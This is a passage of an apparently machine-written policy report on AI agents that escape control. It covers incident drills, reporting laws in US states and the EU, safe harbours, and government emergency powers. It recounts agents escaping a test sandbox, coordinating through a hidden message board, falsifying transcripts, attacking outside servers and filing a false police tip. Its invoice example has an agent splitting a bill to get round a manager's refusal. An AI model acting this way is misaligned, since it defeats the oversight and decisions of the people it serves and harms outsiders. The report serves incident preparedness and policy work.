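According to Johnson, the guidance calls for executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart work, after learning the relevant risks. This is sensible because the team that runs an agent is usually under pressure to get it working again. OpenAI goes further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026. It now believes that developers of the most advanced models should need structured safety documentation before continuing any training run based on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns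 from rewards. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full evidence-based argument of the kind the aviation and nuclear industries use. For the invoice agent, a page would be enough, covering what happened, why it can't happen the same way again, how staff tested that, and what they still don't know.

### A drill for the invoice agent

The company runs the drill on a copy of the agent connected to a test bank account. Only the organiser, who works outside the accounts department, knows the scenario. In the scenario, a supplier has billed 12,000 euros for goods that never arrived, a manager has refused approval, and the agent has paid the bill in three parts.

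| Time | What staff learn | What they decide |
|---|---|---|
| 15:00 | A clerk checking the day's payments sees three of 4,000 euros for one bill. | The clerk does not wait for the agent to explain. |
| 15:03 | Nobody knows whether other bills have the same problem. | The clerk revokes the agent's bank access without asking permission. |
| 15:06 | The supplier has returned overpayments before. | The head of accounts payable sets level 2. |
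| 15:10 | The bank lists 28 payments since 14:30, but the accounts show 27. | She marks the missing bill as paid so that nobody pays it twice. |
| 15:15 | Part of the agent's memory exists only in the running program. | IT staff pause the machine and copy everything before shutting it down. |
| 15:30 | The logs show that the fraud-checking agent suggested splitting the bill. | The level rises to 3. Staff halt the checking agent too and call the finance director. |
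| 15:45 | Fourteen other bills are due today. | Two clerks pay them by hand, each approving the other's payments. |
| 16:30 | The agent split six more bills last month. | Staff check those deliveries and contact the model's developer. |
| 10:00 next day | The new daily limit per supplier has blocked a test payment. | The finance director lets the agent prepare payments, but not send them, for a week. |

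The decision at 15:03 is the most important. At normal speed the agent makes two or three payments in those three minutes, so the delay does little harm. The decision at 15:30 is easier to miss. A team that had halted only the invoice agent might have used the fraud checker to review the clerks' payments.

The company should repeat the drill at an awkward time. If the person on call on a Friday evening can't find the bank's emergency number and takes 47 minutes to cut off access, the agent could make up to 78 more payments under the limit of 100 an hour. The FBI suggests choosing one everyday task, such as a customer paying a bill, and repeating it after each test to confirm that the service still works. Some drills should turn out to be false alarms, and the organiser should thank whoever stopped the agent, because people who expect to be blamed for a false alarm will hesitate to stop the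 agent in a real emergency.

### What would have changed at OpenAI?

The agencies wrote their practices after the Hugging Face attack, so we would expect them to fit it. But the practices would have helped much more with some of OpenAI's decisions than with others.

A control policy might have made the biggest difference. On 27 June, the staff on call had to decide whether messages between supposedly isolated agents justified stopping a test. If OpenAI had already classed such messages as a reason to stop, they would not have had to weigh the test's value against a danger they did not yet understand. On the scale above, the event was at least level 3, since it involved many agents and nobody knew whether its effects were reversible. The policy would have had to cover every run with access to the shared service, not just that test. Clear criteria for near misses could have helped even earlier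 by giving the team that saw the message board in May a reason to report it to the leaders responsible for incidents.

Following the practice on recovery might not have stopped OpenAI from resuming its tests on 7 July, because the company had closed the routes it knew about and could have believed that it had verified containment. To decide differently, it would also have needed to follow the agencies' advice to expect agents to keep finding weaknesses, and to restrict network access to a strict list of approved destinations. Involving executives would have helped only if somebody had told them about the message board.

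Preparation would also have helped on 19 July, when OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin stopping the tests. A rehearsed halt should take minutes, and a complete inventory would have included the version of the model that staff found still running ten days later. A channel for outside reports would probably not have exposed the attack sooner, because a victim can use one only if it knows whose agents attacked it. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own agents until 20 July.

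### What would a victim's plan need?

In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objects that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The structure of the guidance supports him. The first seven practices mostly assume that the organisation controls the agent, but Hugging Face could not revoke the credentials of OpenAI's agents, read their reasoning or decide when they should restart. The other three depend on the operator knowing what its agents have done and being willing to tell people. The NSA encourages all organisations that use such AI to adopt the practices, but that doesn't help a company attacked by an agent it has never used.

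In the agencies' defence, developers are in the best position to prevent these attacks, and better containment at OpenAI would have protected Hugging Face more than any emergency plan of its own. Victims also have other guidance. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) describes a CISA alert from 30 November about criminals who attack with AI agents. According to the alert, these tools exploit the same vulnerabilities with the same techniques as before, only faster and against more targets. Ordinary defences should therefore also work against a runaway agent if they are fast enough.

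If a manager has to approve every disconnection, approval may come too late. The FBI cites one firm's finding that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first system they reached. Another firm found that in the fastest quarter of intrusions, the intruders were stealing data within 72 minutes.

A victim's plan would share much with any plan for a cyberattack, but it needs some additions:

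- **A security contact that someone reads.** Anthropic could not reach one of the first three organisations it tried to warn. Staff should confirm that a warning is genuine by contacting the developer through its public website, since a fraudster could send a fake one.
- **Permission to disconnect.** Responders should be able to end sessions and isolate systems before they know whether the attacker is a person, an agent under instruction or an agent acting on its own.
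- **Records that identify the operator.** Network addresses, access keys and messages left by the agent may reveal who runs it or which cloud company hosts it. The cloud company may be able to stop it before anyone finds the owner.
- **Questions for the operator.** Has it halted every copy? What did the agents read, change or pass on? Will it preserve its logs and share the relevant parts? Who will confirm that it has deleted any stolen data?
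- **A search for what the agent left.** In the Mythos 5 incident, stopping the agent would not have cleaned up the machines that had already installed its booby-trapped package.

The victim should carry out its own search whatever the operator reports, because the operator may not know the full extent of the incident. Anthropic's first review, for example, was incomplete. NIST plans to update its general incident-response guide and to clarify how developers, deployers and users should coordinate. A bystander whose server an agent breaks into may be none of these, so NIST would need to include victims too.

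## Who must be told about an agent incident, and what must be recorded?

When an agent breaks into somebody else's computers, usually only its operator has records showing what the agent did and why. Reporting laws are meant to get some of that information to regulators, victims and other developers, but they cover very few agents and very few incidents. According to Fischer and Presta, no US federal law clearly requires a company to report that an agent has escaped its limits. Reporting therefore depends on the laws of three states and the EU, and otherwise on the companies' own judgement.

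### The legal duties

California acted first, with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. New York followed with the RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the third state law built on the same template. All three apply to "frontier developers", which train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1420* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define a "critical safety incident" just as California does, as any of four events:

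- Somebody accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. In that incident, a model must help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade control.
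- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The code of practice adds deadlines for developers that sign it. The New York deadlines below come from the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026).

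| Rule | What counts | Who reports | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incident | Frontier developers | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe it |
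| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Critical safety incident | Frontier developers | The emergency management agency and the Attorney General | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred |
| All three states | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Frontier developers | The police or another suitable authority | 24 hours after discovering the risk |
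| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Death or serious harm to health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| EU code of practice | As above, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Developers who signed the safety chapter | The AI Office | First report within 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other harms |

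The 24-hour rule applies only to critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds require that somebody has already suffered harm. So if a developer discovers that an escaped agent is about to cause a first injury, the rule applies only if the agent has also deceived the developer in the way the fourth kind describes.

The company with the invoice agent has none of these duties, because it trains no models, but it may have others. If the agent leaks personal data in the EU, for example, data-protection law generally gives the company 72 hours to tell the authorities. Matias and Zhang argue that reporting should cover everyone who supplies or deploys AI models. They cite a University of Toronto experiment from June 2026, in which publicly available models powered a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. The models ran on local machines, so their developers would not have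 seen the worm and could not have reported it.

### The Hugging Face intrusion under state law

At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said that OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that the state's Attorney General is investigating anyway.

Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth kind of incident could apply. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines each of the conditions for that kind.

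The first condition is deception. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. The later finding that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts makes deception easier to argue. But OpenAI says the tampering never reached the logs that its monitors read. If so, it may not have subverted the monitoring.

SB 53's exception for tests probably doesn't help OpenAI. The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, though Mission Local describes it as covering incidents outside an evaluation. ExploitGym is designed to measure how well agents attack software, not to make them deceive OpenAI.

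The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which the law lists. But the law also requires a foreseeable risk of mass casualties or enormous losses, and Arnold and Llerena consider the intrusion too remote from either. The state's conclusion is therefore a reasonable reading of the law, though it makes the law look badly designed.

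Arnold and Llerena point out that the definition is circular. A developer may need to investigate to learn whether an agent was deceptive or what the incident implies about future risk, but a report is meant to produce that information. They would make unexpected behaviour, dangerous abilities and failed safeguards reportable even if no one has been hurt.

A broader definition of a reportable incident would have mattered much more than a shorter deadline. OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public within a day or so of finding the link to its agents, well within every state's limit. But OpenAI had discovered on 5 July that agents had taken control of its own systems. If the law had also covered that, a 72-hour limit would have required a report by 8 July, three days before the agents attacked Hugging Face. California's 15-day limit would have run until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

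Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the intrusion. That bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have required annual outside audits and a kill switch. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 but now want SB 53 strengthened. The Office of Emergency Services replies that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is a fair reason to exclude a stolen laptop, but a weaker one for excluding an attack by a company's own agents on someone else.

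### Did OpenAI have to tell the EU?

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the intrusion. Fischer and Presta report that the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. But it is unclear whether OpenAI had a duty to report the intrusion at all.

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), requires harm. Hugging Face is important to AI developers, but it is not obviously critical infrastructure, and nothing suggests that the disruption was irreversible. The strongest argument for a duty to report is probably that the incident caused "serious harm to property", since agents took control of servers and copied private code. But DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. The definition also refers to incidents involving an "AI system", while Article 55 regulates the developers of models.

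The European Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they aren't binding, so they don't settle the question. The code of practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, has a similar rule. Its five-day reporting limit would have ended on 25 July if it began when OpenAI found the link. The code is voluntary, but a company that relies on it to show compliance would struggle to explain ignoring its reporting deadlines.

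According to act legal, the Commission's reporting template makes clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This may reassure some companies, but others may notice that OpenAI came under investigation after making a report that the law might not have required.

### What the White House demanded

President Trump formed the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials, in late September 2026. In October, after Anthropic disclosed that Claude had submitted US visa applications, the task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

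The demand does not appear to have legal force. A task force cannot create a reporting duty just by announcing one, and Stan reports that the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, on 15 October. A company might still comply to stay on good terms with the government.

The task force has put Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, in charge of designing the reporting system. It should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, in which a user manipulates a model into ignoring its rules. That scope is broader than NIST, NSA and CISA's definition of a control incident, which leaves out actions that an attacker directs. Unless officials align the two, a developer will have to classify each event twice. The task force has until about 12 February 2027, 120 days after the October meeting, to settle how the government should handle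 the technology.

Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that in mid-November the task force advised federal agencies to limit, for the following 12 months, the regulatory liability of companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. Officials were concerned that the agencies' existing standards for taking action discouraged companies from sharing information. The advice leaves each agency to decide what to do.

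### Three clocks

Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, uses the false tip to Philadelphia's police to show why a single figure for a report's delay is misleading. An incident has at least three important times: when it occurred, when the operator detected it, and when the operator notified the people affected.

| Incidents in 2026 | Occurred | Operator detected | Operator notified victims |
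|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first three break-ins | Earliest in April | By 24 July | 27 July (two of three reached) |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | From 11 July | 20 July | 20 July |
| Claude's false police tip | 18 July | Late September | 7 October |

In all three cases, most of the delay came before detection. The laws do little to shorten this delay, because their deadlines start only when the developer knows something about the incident. Anthropic took about ten weeks to notice the police tip. Even if the tip had been reportable, those weeks would not have counted against a deadline. A law could reduce the delay by requiring developers to search the records of high-risk tests within, say, 30 days.

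The laws also differ in when the reporting deadline starts to run. California uses the word "discovering" without defining it, so a company might argue that it had not discovered an incident until its investigation was complete. New York gives two starting points joined by "or", and a company might claim whichever came later. Illinois has the clearest rule of the three, using only the point when the developer knew enough to reasonably believe an incident had occurred.

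Companies can meet an early deadline and still produce a good report. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first and a thorough report after the company has dealt with the incident. All three states already let developers amend their reports. OpenAI took a month to tell Australia about a breach of a government website, and has since said that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

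### What a useful record holds

The states require very little detail. California's form must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. OpenAI could have met those requirements with one paragraph on the Hugging Face intrusion that didn't mention the message board.

According to Arnold and Llerena, a better report would explain how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, and how their safeguards differed from those on public models. It would also cover whether there were earlier warnings, how long it took to stop the agents, and whether any harm is continuing. Hoefer notes that the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA also calls for tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of the agents' actions and a root cause analysis.

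A small company can record the same things on one page. Suppose the invoice agent really does split a bill after a manager has refused to approve it:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Occurred | 9 November 2026, 14:32 to 14:34 |
| Detected | 15:00, by a clerk checking the day's payments |
| Notified | Bank at 15:12, supplier at 15:40, the model's developer on 10 November |
| Agents involved | The invoice agent and the fraud-checking agent, with the exact model version, permissions and bank credential in use |
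| Events | A manager refused a bill of 12,000 euros. The agent paid it in three parts of 4,000. |
| Cause | The approval limit applied to each payment and not to the total. The fraud-checking agent suggested the split. Nobody yet knows why the model treated a refusal as something to work around. |
| Damage | 12,000 euros paid for goods that never arrived. The bank has recovered 8,000. |
| Fixes | A daily limit per supplier, tested on 10 November. The finance director will have it tested again on 10 December. |
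| Evidence | The bank's list of payments and both agents' logs, in storage that neither agent can edit |

The entry on cause is the most useful to other companies and the easiest to get wrong, so it should separate what the company has established from what it is guessing. Anthropic first attributed its break-ins mainly to badly configured tests, then changed its explanation after running experiments. A report written in July and never amended would have misled its readers.

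### GovAI's seven recommendations

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends seven changes to the state and EU rules.

1. **Include near misses.** OpenAI's message board was a near miss in May, weeks before agents attacked Hugging Face. Developers might have thousands of minor cases, so a monthly summary would be more practical than a separate report on each.
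2. **Include training, evaluation and internal use.** Most of the known incidents of 2026 happened in tests. The state laws already ask whether an incident involved internal use, but their requirement of severe harm excludes nearly everything that happens there.
3. **Require independent investigations of serious cases.** OpenAI agreed terms with METR and Redwood that excluded its own handling of the emergency. An investigator with legal powers could have asked why staff let a test continue on 27 June.
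4. **Make it easier to identify whose agent it was.** Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. Labels on an agent's network traffic would help, but a runaway agent might remove them, so operators should also log outgoing connections where agents cannot reach the log.
5. **Specify which data developers must keep.** Anthropic could find a break-in from January seven months later only because it still had the transcripts.
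6. **Pilot safe harbours.** These are rules that protect companies from some legal consequences if they report early and candidly.
7. **Require plans to fix failures, check that companies carry them out and share the lessons.** OpenAI's and Anthropic's models both attacked real organisations in tests from the same supplier, so a warning from one company could have prompted the other to check.

The first two recommendations matter most, because nobody can investigate or learn from an incident that stays secret. The last recommendation would build on an existing agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, under which companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The agreement covers only risks to national security and public safety, and it is unclear how companies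 use it.

### Can companies afford to be candid?

A good report describes what failed, when staff knew and which safeguards were missing. Hoefer points out that this information would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to an engineer trying to prevent the next incident. The state laws exempt reports from public-records requests, but they don't stop officials from acting on the reports. In Illinois, reports go directly to the Attorney General. In California, the Attorney General enforces SB 53 and can pass reports to other agencies.

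A company can expect to lose less money by hiding an incident than by reporting it. Suppose an incident would cost the company *L* in claims and fines if it became known, an unreported incident has a probability *q* of coming out anyway, and the fine for failing to report is *P*. Reporting costs *L*, while silence costs *q*(*L* + *P*) on average. SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million per violation and allows it only for companies with annual revenue above $500 million. If *L* is $10 million, *q* is 20% and *P* is $1 million, reporting costs $10 million and silence costs $2.2 million on average.

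A safe harbour would have to remove more than 78% of the liability to make reporting cheaper than silence. If audits and preserved logs raised the chance of discovery to 50%, silence would cost an expected $5.5 million, and removing just over 45% of the liability would be enough. Safe harbours therefore work best alongside other ways of uncovering incidents. SB 53 provides one such way by protecting safety staff who tell the Attorney General about a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

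Companies consider more than money when deciding what to disclose, and some have been candid without protection. OpenAI and Anthropic both published long accounts of their own failures. Their risk of criminal charges may also be limited. Fischer and Presta explain that the main US hacking law requires proof of intentional access, which is hard to show when an agent acts by itself. But Google waited nearly two months to disclose Gemini's break-ins, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Mission Local reports that Reuters was the first to link OpenAI to agents that hijacked a German website in May.

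US aviation has a good model for safe harbours. Pilots can report mistakes in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and the aviation regulator waives penalties for most unintentional violations if the pilot reports within ten days. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, considers whether a regulator or another government agency should receive the reports. NIST's role would be closer to NASA's than a state attorney general's would, and NIST already accepts voluntary reports of control incidents and near misses.

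The strongest objection to safe harbours is that a reckless company could escape liability by filing a report, leaving its victims to pay for the damage. A legislature could prevent this by making the report inadmissible as evidence while keeping the company liable for its conduct. Hugging Face, for example, could not use OpenAI's report in court, but it could still use its own logs to prove its losses and claim compensation. A company would lose the protection if it reported late, left out important facts or had broken an earlier promise to fix the same fault.

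The White House's November advice falls well short of this. It cannot bind state attorneys general, courts or private plaintiffs, and a company that reports in the eleventh month cannot be sure the protection will outlast the investigation. For voluntary schemes, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes that developers pay a deposit on joining and get it back gradually if they participate in good faith. That would make silence more expensive without a new law, provided companies agreed to join.

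### What public databases add and miss

Several organisations collect AI incidents in public databases. Someone filling in a risk register can use these to check whether a failure has happened before. The databases also apply common categories to incidents that companies describe in different ways. But according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (2025), the few independent databases rely mainly on news and other public reports. An incident that a company keeps secret won't be in them, and near misses seldom make the news.

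*Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*, an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, classifies the break-ins by industry, affected parties and type of harm, and collects news articles about them. AI software wrote the summary and chose the labels, and some of the information is outdated or wrong. The entry counts three organisations, but Anthropic later found a fourth incident. It attributes the break-ins to misconfigured tests, which is no longer Anthropic's full explanation. It also lists the system's task as detecting events and anomalies, although the models were attacking computers.

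A researcher could use such an entry to find the original reports, but not to calculate how often agents fail, because it doesn't include the number of test runs. Official data could eventually be better. California must publish anonymised figures on critical safety incidents every year from 2027. But Fischer and Presta find that no breakout so far has clearly met the legal definition of such an incident, so the first figures may not include any breakouts.

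## What could a government do if an agent's owner could not stop it?

Most emergency plans for agents assume that the owner can switch the agent off. The invoice company can do this because its agent is useless without the company's servers and bank credentials. But suppose a software company's agent has stolen access keys and started copies of itself on other organisations' servers at three cloud companies. The copies would keep running even after the owner revoked every credential it had given the agent. Nobody has reported a case this severe. If one occurred, the owner would need cloud companies, network operators and banks to stop the agent. They would have no obligation to the owner, so a government might have to order them to act.

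### The gaps RAND found

The research organisation RAND studied such emergencies in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, July 2025). The study defines loss of control as a situation where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

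They found that governments had no agreed list of warning signs. Detection relied on developers testing and monitoring their own models, with little outside checking. Companies' safety policies differed on when to escalate a problem, and there was no clear threshold for treating an incident as an emergency. Firewalls and malware scanners might not contain an AI system that had gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed.

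Somani and colleagues recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition and detection criteria. Governments should also track computing resources, consider mandatory incident reports and protect whistleblowers. Developers should write escalation procedures, rehearse them and prepare containment measures that work quickly.

Governments have since made the most progress on reporting, mainly through the US state laws and the EU's code of practice. In its AI Action Plan, also from July 2025, the US government told NIST to help bring AI into the standards and equipment of incident-response teams. Raunak and Cihon note that this includes "fly-away kits", the portable gear a team takes to an incident. The October 2026 practices on control incidents partly fulfil that instruction. But the think tank CNAS (2025) called the Action Plan a high-level blueprint that left questions about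 authority unanswered, and most still are.

### Who holds which power

A government facing a runaway agent has five decisions to make. Most of the powers below come from general emergency, trade or product law.

| Decision | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the event | No federal body has a clear right to a report. Some states do. | The AI Security Institute studies models, but developers have no general duty to report a loss of control. | The AI Office receives serious-incident reports from developers. | AI providers monitor their services and report incidents to the authorities. |
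| Declare an emergency | The president | Ministers, by making emergency regulations | Each member state | Governments at each level, with the State Council (the cabinet) handling the gravest cases |
| Take command | No public plan names a lead agency for loss of control. | A lead department, working through the COBR crisis committee | Each member state. The AI Office deals with the developer. | The State Council, in the gravest cases |
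| Choose measures | The Commerce Department can restrict exports of a model. No agency has a dedicated shutdown power. | Ministers can make broad temporary rules, but none of their powers is specific to AI. | The Commission can request that a developer withdraw a general-purpose model, and fine it for refusing. | Regulators can suspend an AI service, and the State Council can restrict networks in an area. |
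| Declare it over | The president or Congress | Regulations lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones. | Each member state | The authority that imposed the measures |

### Recognising and declaring the emergency

Officials can't recognise a loss of control until they agree on what it is. *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident* reports that the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, uses the term for a model taking a risky action that its developer did not intend. The 2026 International AI Safety Report uses it only when AI systems are operating outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The attack on Hugging Face would count under the bill but not under the Safety Report, because OpenAI regained control once it noticed, and doing so was not extremely costly. Officials could argue either way under RAND's definition. Apollo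 Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes policymakers as having to act without a shared, usable understanding of the term.

A severity scale can help if it prompts action early enough. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* sets out five levels. At level 3, several incidents in everyday use show a consistent pattern. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm. By level 5, corrective measures no longer work and few options for containment remain. A government that waits until it is certain that level 5 has been reached will have waited too long, so it should probably bring the relevant agencies together at level 3 and have emergency orders ready by level 4.

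*When should an AI incident trigger an international response* adds that escalation rules fail unless definitions are agreed and the people applying the rules have the data they need. Loss of control is one of the areas with the largest gaps in definitions. One solution is to choose a measurable trigger in advance. In the example above, the trigger could be that copies of an agent are still running an hour after its owner revoked its credentials. A cloud company could check that without knowing the agent's motives.

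The Kill Switch Act has a trigger of this kind. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* lists the incidents the bill would cover, including unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage, sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction, and concealing a capability from monitors. The last two are more useful in an emergency because officials would not have to wait for casualties.

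Even with good triggers, the early signs may look like ordinary faults. In November 2026, disruptions hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN within days of each other. Giella (2026) reports in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* that the administration investigated and insists that the incidents were not linked. A runaway agent could spread during such an investigation.

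China has gone furthest in writing AI into its general emergency system. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025) reports that the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That September, a national standards committee issued a guide for generative AI services that sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. The guide follows the four phases of Chinese emergency law: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. But Zhang and colleagues say that China's AI rules mostly target harmful content and security problems, and that its preparations for catastrophes remain underdeveloped.

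Britain has recorded the risk but has not given anyone new powers to deal with it. In a February answer to Parliament, a minister said that the technology department's own AI risk register includes loss-of-control scenarios (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

### Taking command

When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack in July, Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, received a briefing and monitored the situation. That was enough because the attack had already ended. In a continuing emergency, somebody would have to choose between competing requests, such as the cloud companies' request for time and a hospital's request to stay connected. In an ordinary cyberattack, the FBI pursues the attacker and CISA helps the victims, but neither has the job of making a developer and its suppliers stop an agent that no criminal controls. The White House's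 Super Intelligence Force could assign that job before its February deadline.

The EU has a different problem because its AI Office knows the developers, while national governments run the police and oversee hospitals and power grids. If the agent's copies were on servers in Ireland, Germany and Poland, three governments would each command part of the response.

### Orders that the owner cannot obey

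Governments exercise nearly all their existing powers by giving orders to the developer. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used an export law to make Anthropic withdraw two models with advanced hacking abilities. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, calls this step awkward. The order worked because Anthropic was able to comply. The models returned on 1 July.

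Whether such an order would stop a runaway agent depends on where its model runs. Most agents are fairly simple programs that rely on a model on the developer's or a cloud company's servers to make each decision. If the developer suspends the model, every copy of the agent loses the ability to make decisions, wherever it is running. But if the agent has its own copy of the model, because it stole the weights or anyone can download them, suspending the developer's model won't stop it.

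The Kill Switch Act would strengthen the first kind of order. Developers earning at least $500 million a year from a model that cost over $100 million to train would have to be able to stop it running, cut off its users and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could order a slowdown or shutdown. Defying an order would cost up to $20 million a day. No federal law currently requires developers to keep a working off switch, so the Act would be an improvement, but it would do little about a downloadable model from a small company.

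The bill has sponsors from both parties. One of them, Ted Lieu, is the new chair of the House Democratic caucus and wants Congress to pass it before new members arrive in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Democrats will then control both houses, but Giella notes that Trump threatened before the election to veto their legislation.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, argued in September 2025 that British ministers need AI-specific powers. Its director of AI policy told TIME that in a crisis the government might be "scrambling to find levers". Burges Salmon's *Preparing for AI emergencies* lists the powers sought: to obtain information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to their models. In May 2026, TechRound reported that 11 MPs were backing an amendment to let ministers turn off data centres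 or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk.

The government says it will legislate where evidence shows serious gaps, according to an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*. Emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 can cover almost anything, so ministers could argue that there is no gap. But a cloud company can't rehearse an order that nobody has drafted, and a specific power would let the company and the government work out beforehand whom to call, what to disconnect and how to confirm that an order is genuine.

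No British law can fully solve the problem of foreign ownership. Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) warns that foreign companies or their governments could make servers in British data centres unusable by restricting access. Britain's dependence on these companies also matters in an emergency, because it could cut the power to a data centre but might need an American company's help to find and stop one customer's agent running there.

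### The measures and their collateral damage

A government can choose from a few kinds of measure, each of which also harms people who have nothing to do with the agent.

| Measure | Who carries it out | When it fails | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw credentials | Banks, cloud companies and others that issued them | The agent holds credentials nobody knows about. | Other software that shares the credentials stops, perhaps including a clinic's booking system. |
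| Suspend a model | The developer, or cloud companies that host it | The agent has its own copy of the model. | Every customer loses the model. Doctors may lose their note-taking software and banks a fraud check. |
| Isolate networks | Network operators and cloud companies | The agent has already spread beyond the isolated part. | Card payments, remote monitoring of patients and emergency calls may fail. |
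| Cut computing power | Data-centre operators | Copies are running in other data centres. | Other customers go offline, perhaps including a hospital's records and a bank's accounts. |
| Cut electricity | Grid operators | The data centre has its own generators. | Homes, water pumps and life-support equipment lose power. |

Responders should start with the narrowest measure that could work. If the agent is using 200 of the 50,000 servers in a data centre, suspending its accounts affects 0.4% of the servers, whereas closing the data centre affects all of them. But narrow measures require accurate information, and an operator that can't tell which servers the agent is using may have to disconnect thousands.

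*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) proposes matching the response to the cause and severity of the incident. If the loss of control is accidental, as when many agents react to each other too fast for people to intervene, it recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs designed for a quick reset, like the trading halts that stock exchanges use when prices plunge. If an AI system is deliberately resisting control, it recommends a planned series of steps that officials authorise one by one. These begin with closer monitoring and isolating particular systems, then move to closing networks and denying computing power, and in the worst case to shutting down power and other critical infrastructure.

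Circuit breakers are the more practical half of this proposal, since governments and companies could install them now without much political difficulty. The other half depends on officials knowing whether an AI system is resisting on purpose. Anthropic needed weeks of experiments to work out why its own models had attacked outsiders, so officials are unlikely to know within the first hour of an emergency. Gruetzemacher's framework also leaves out detection and verification, a serious omission for the harshest steps, because cutting a region's electricity over a false alarm would itself be a disaster.

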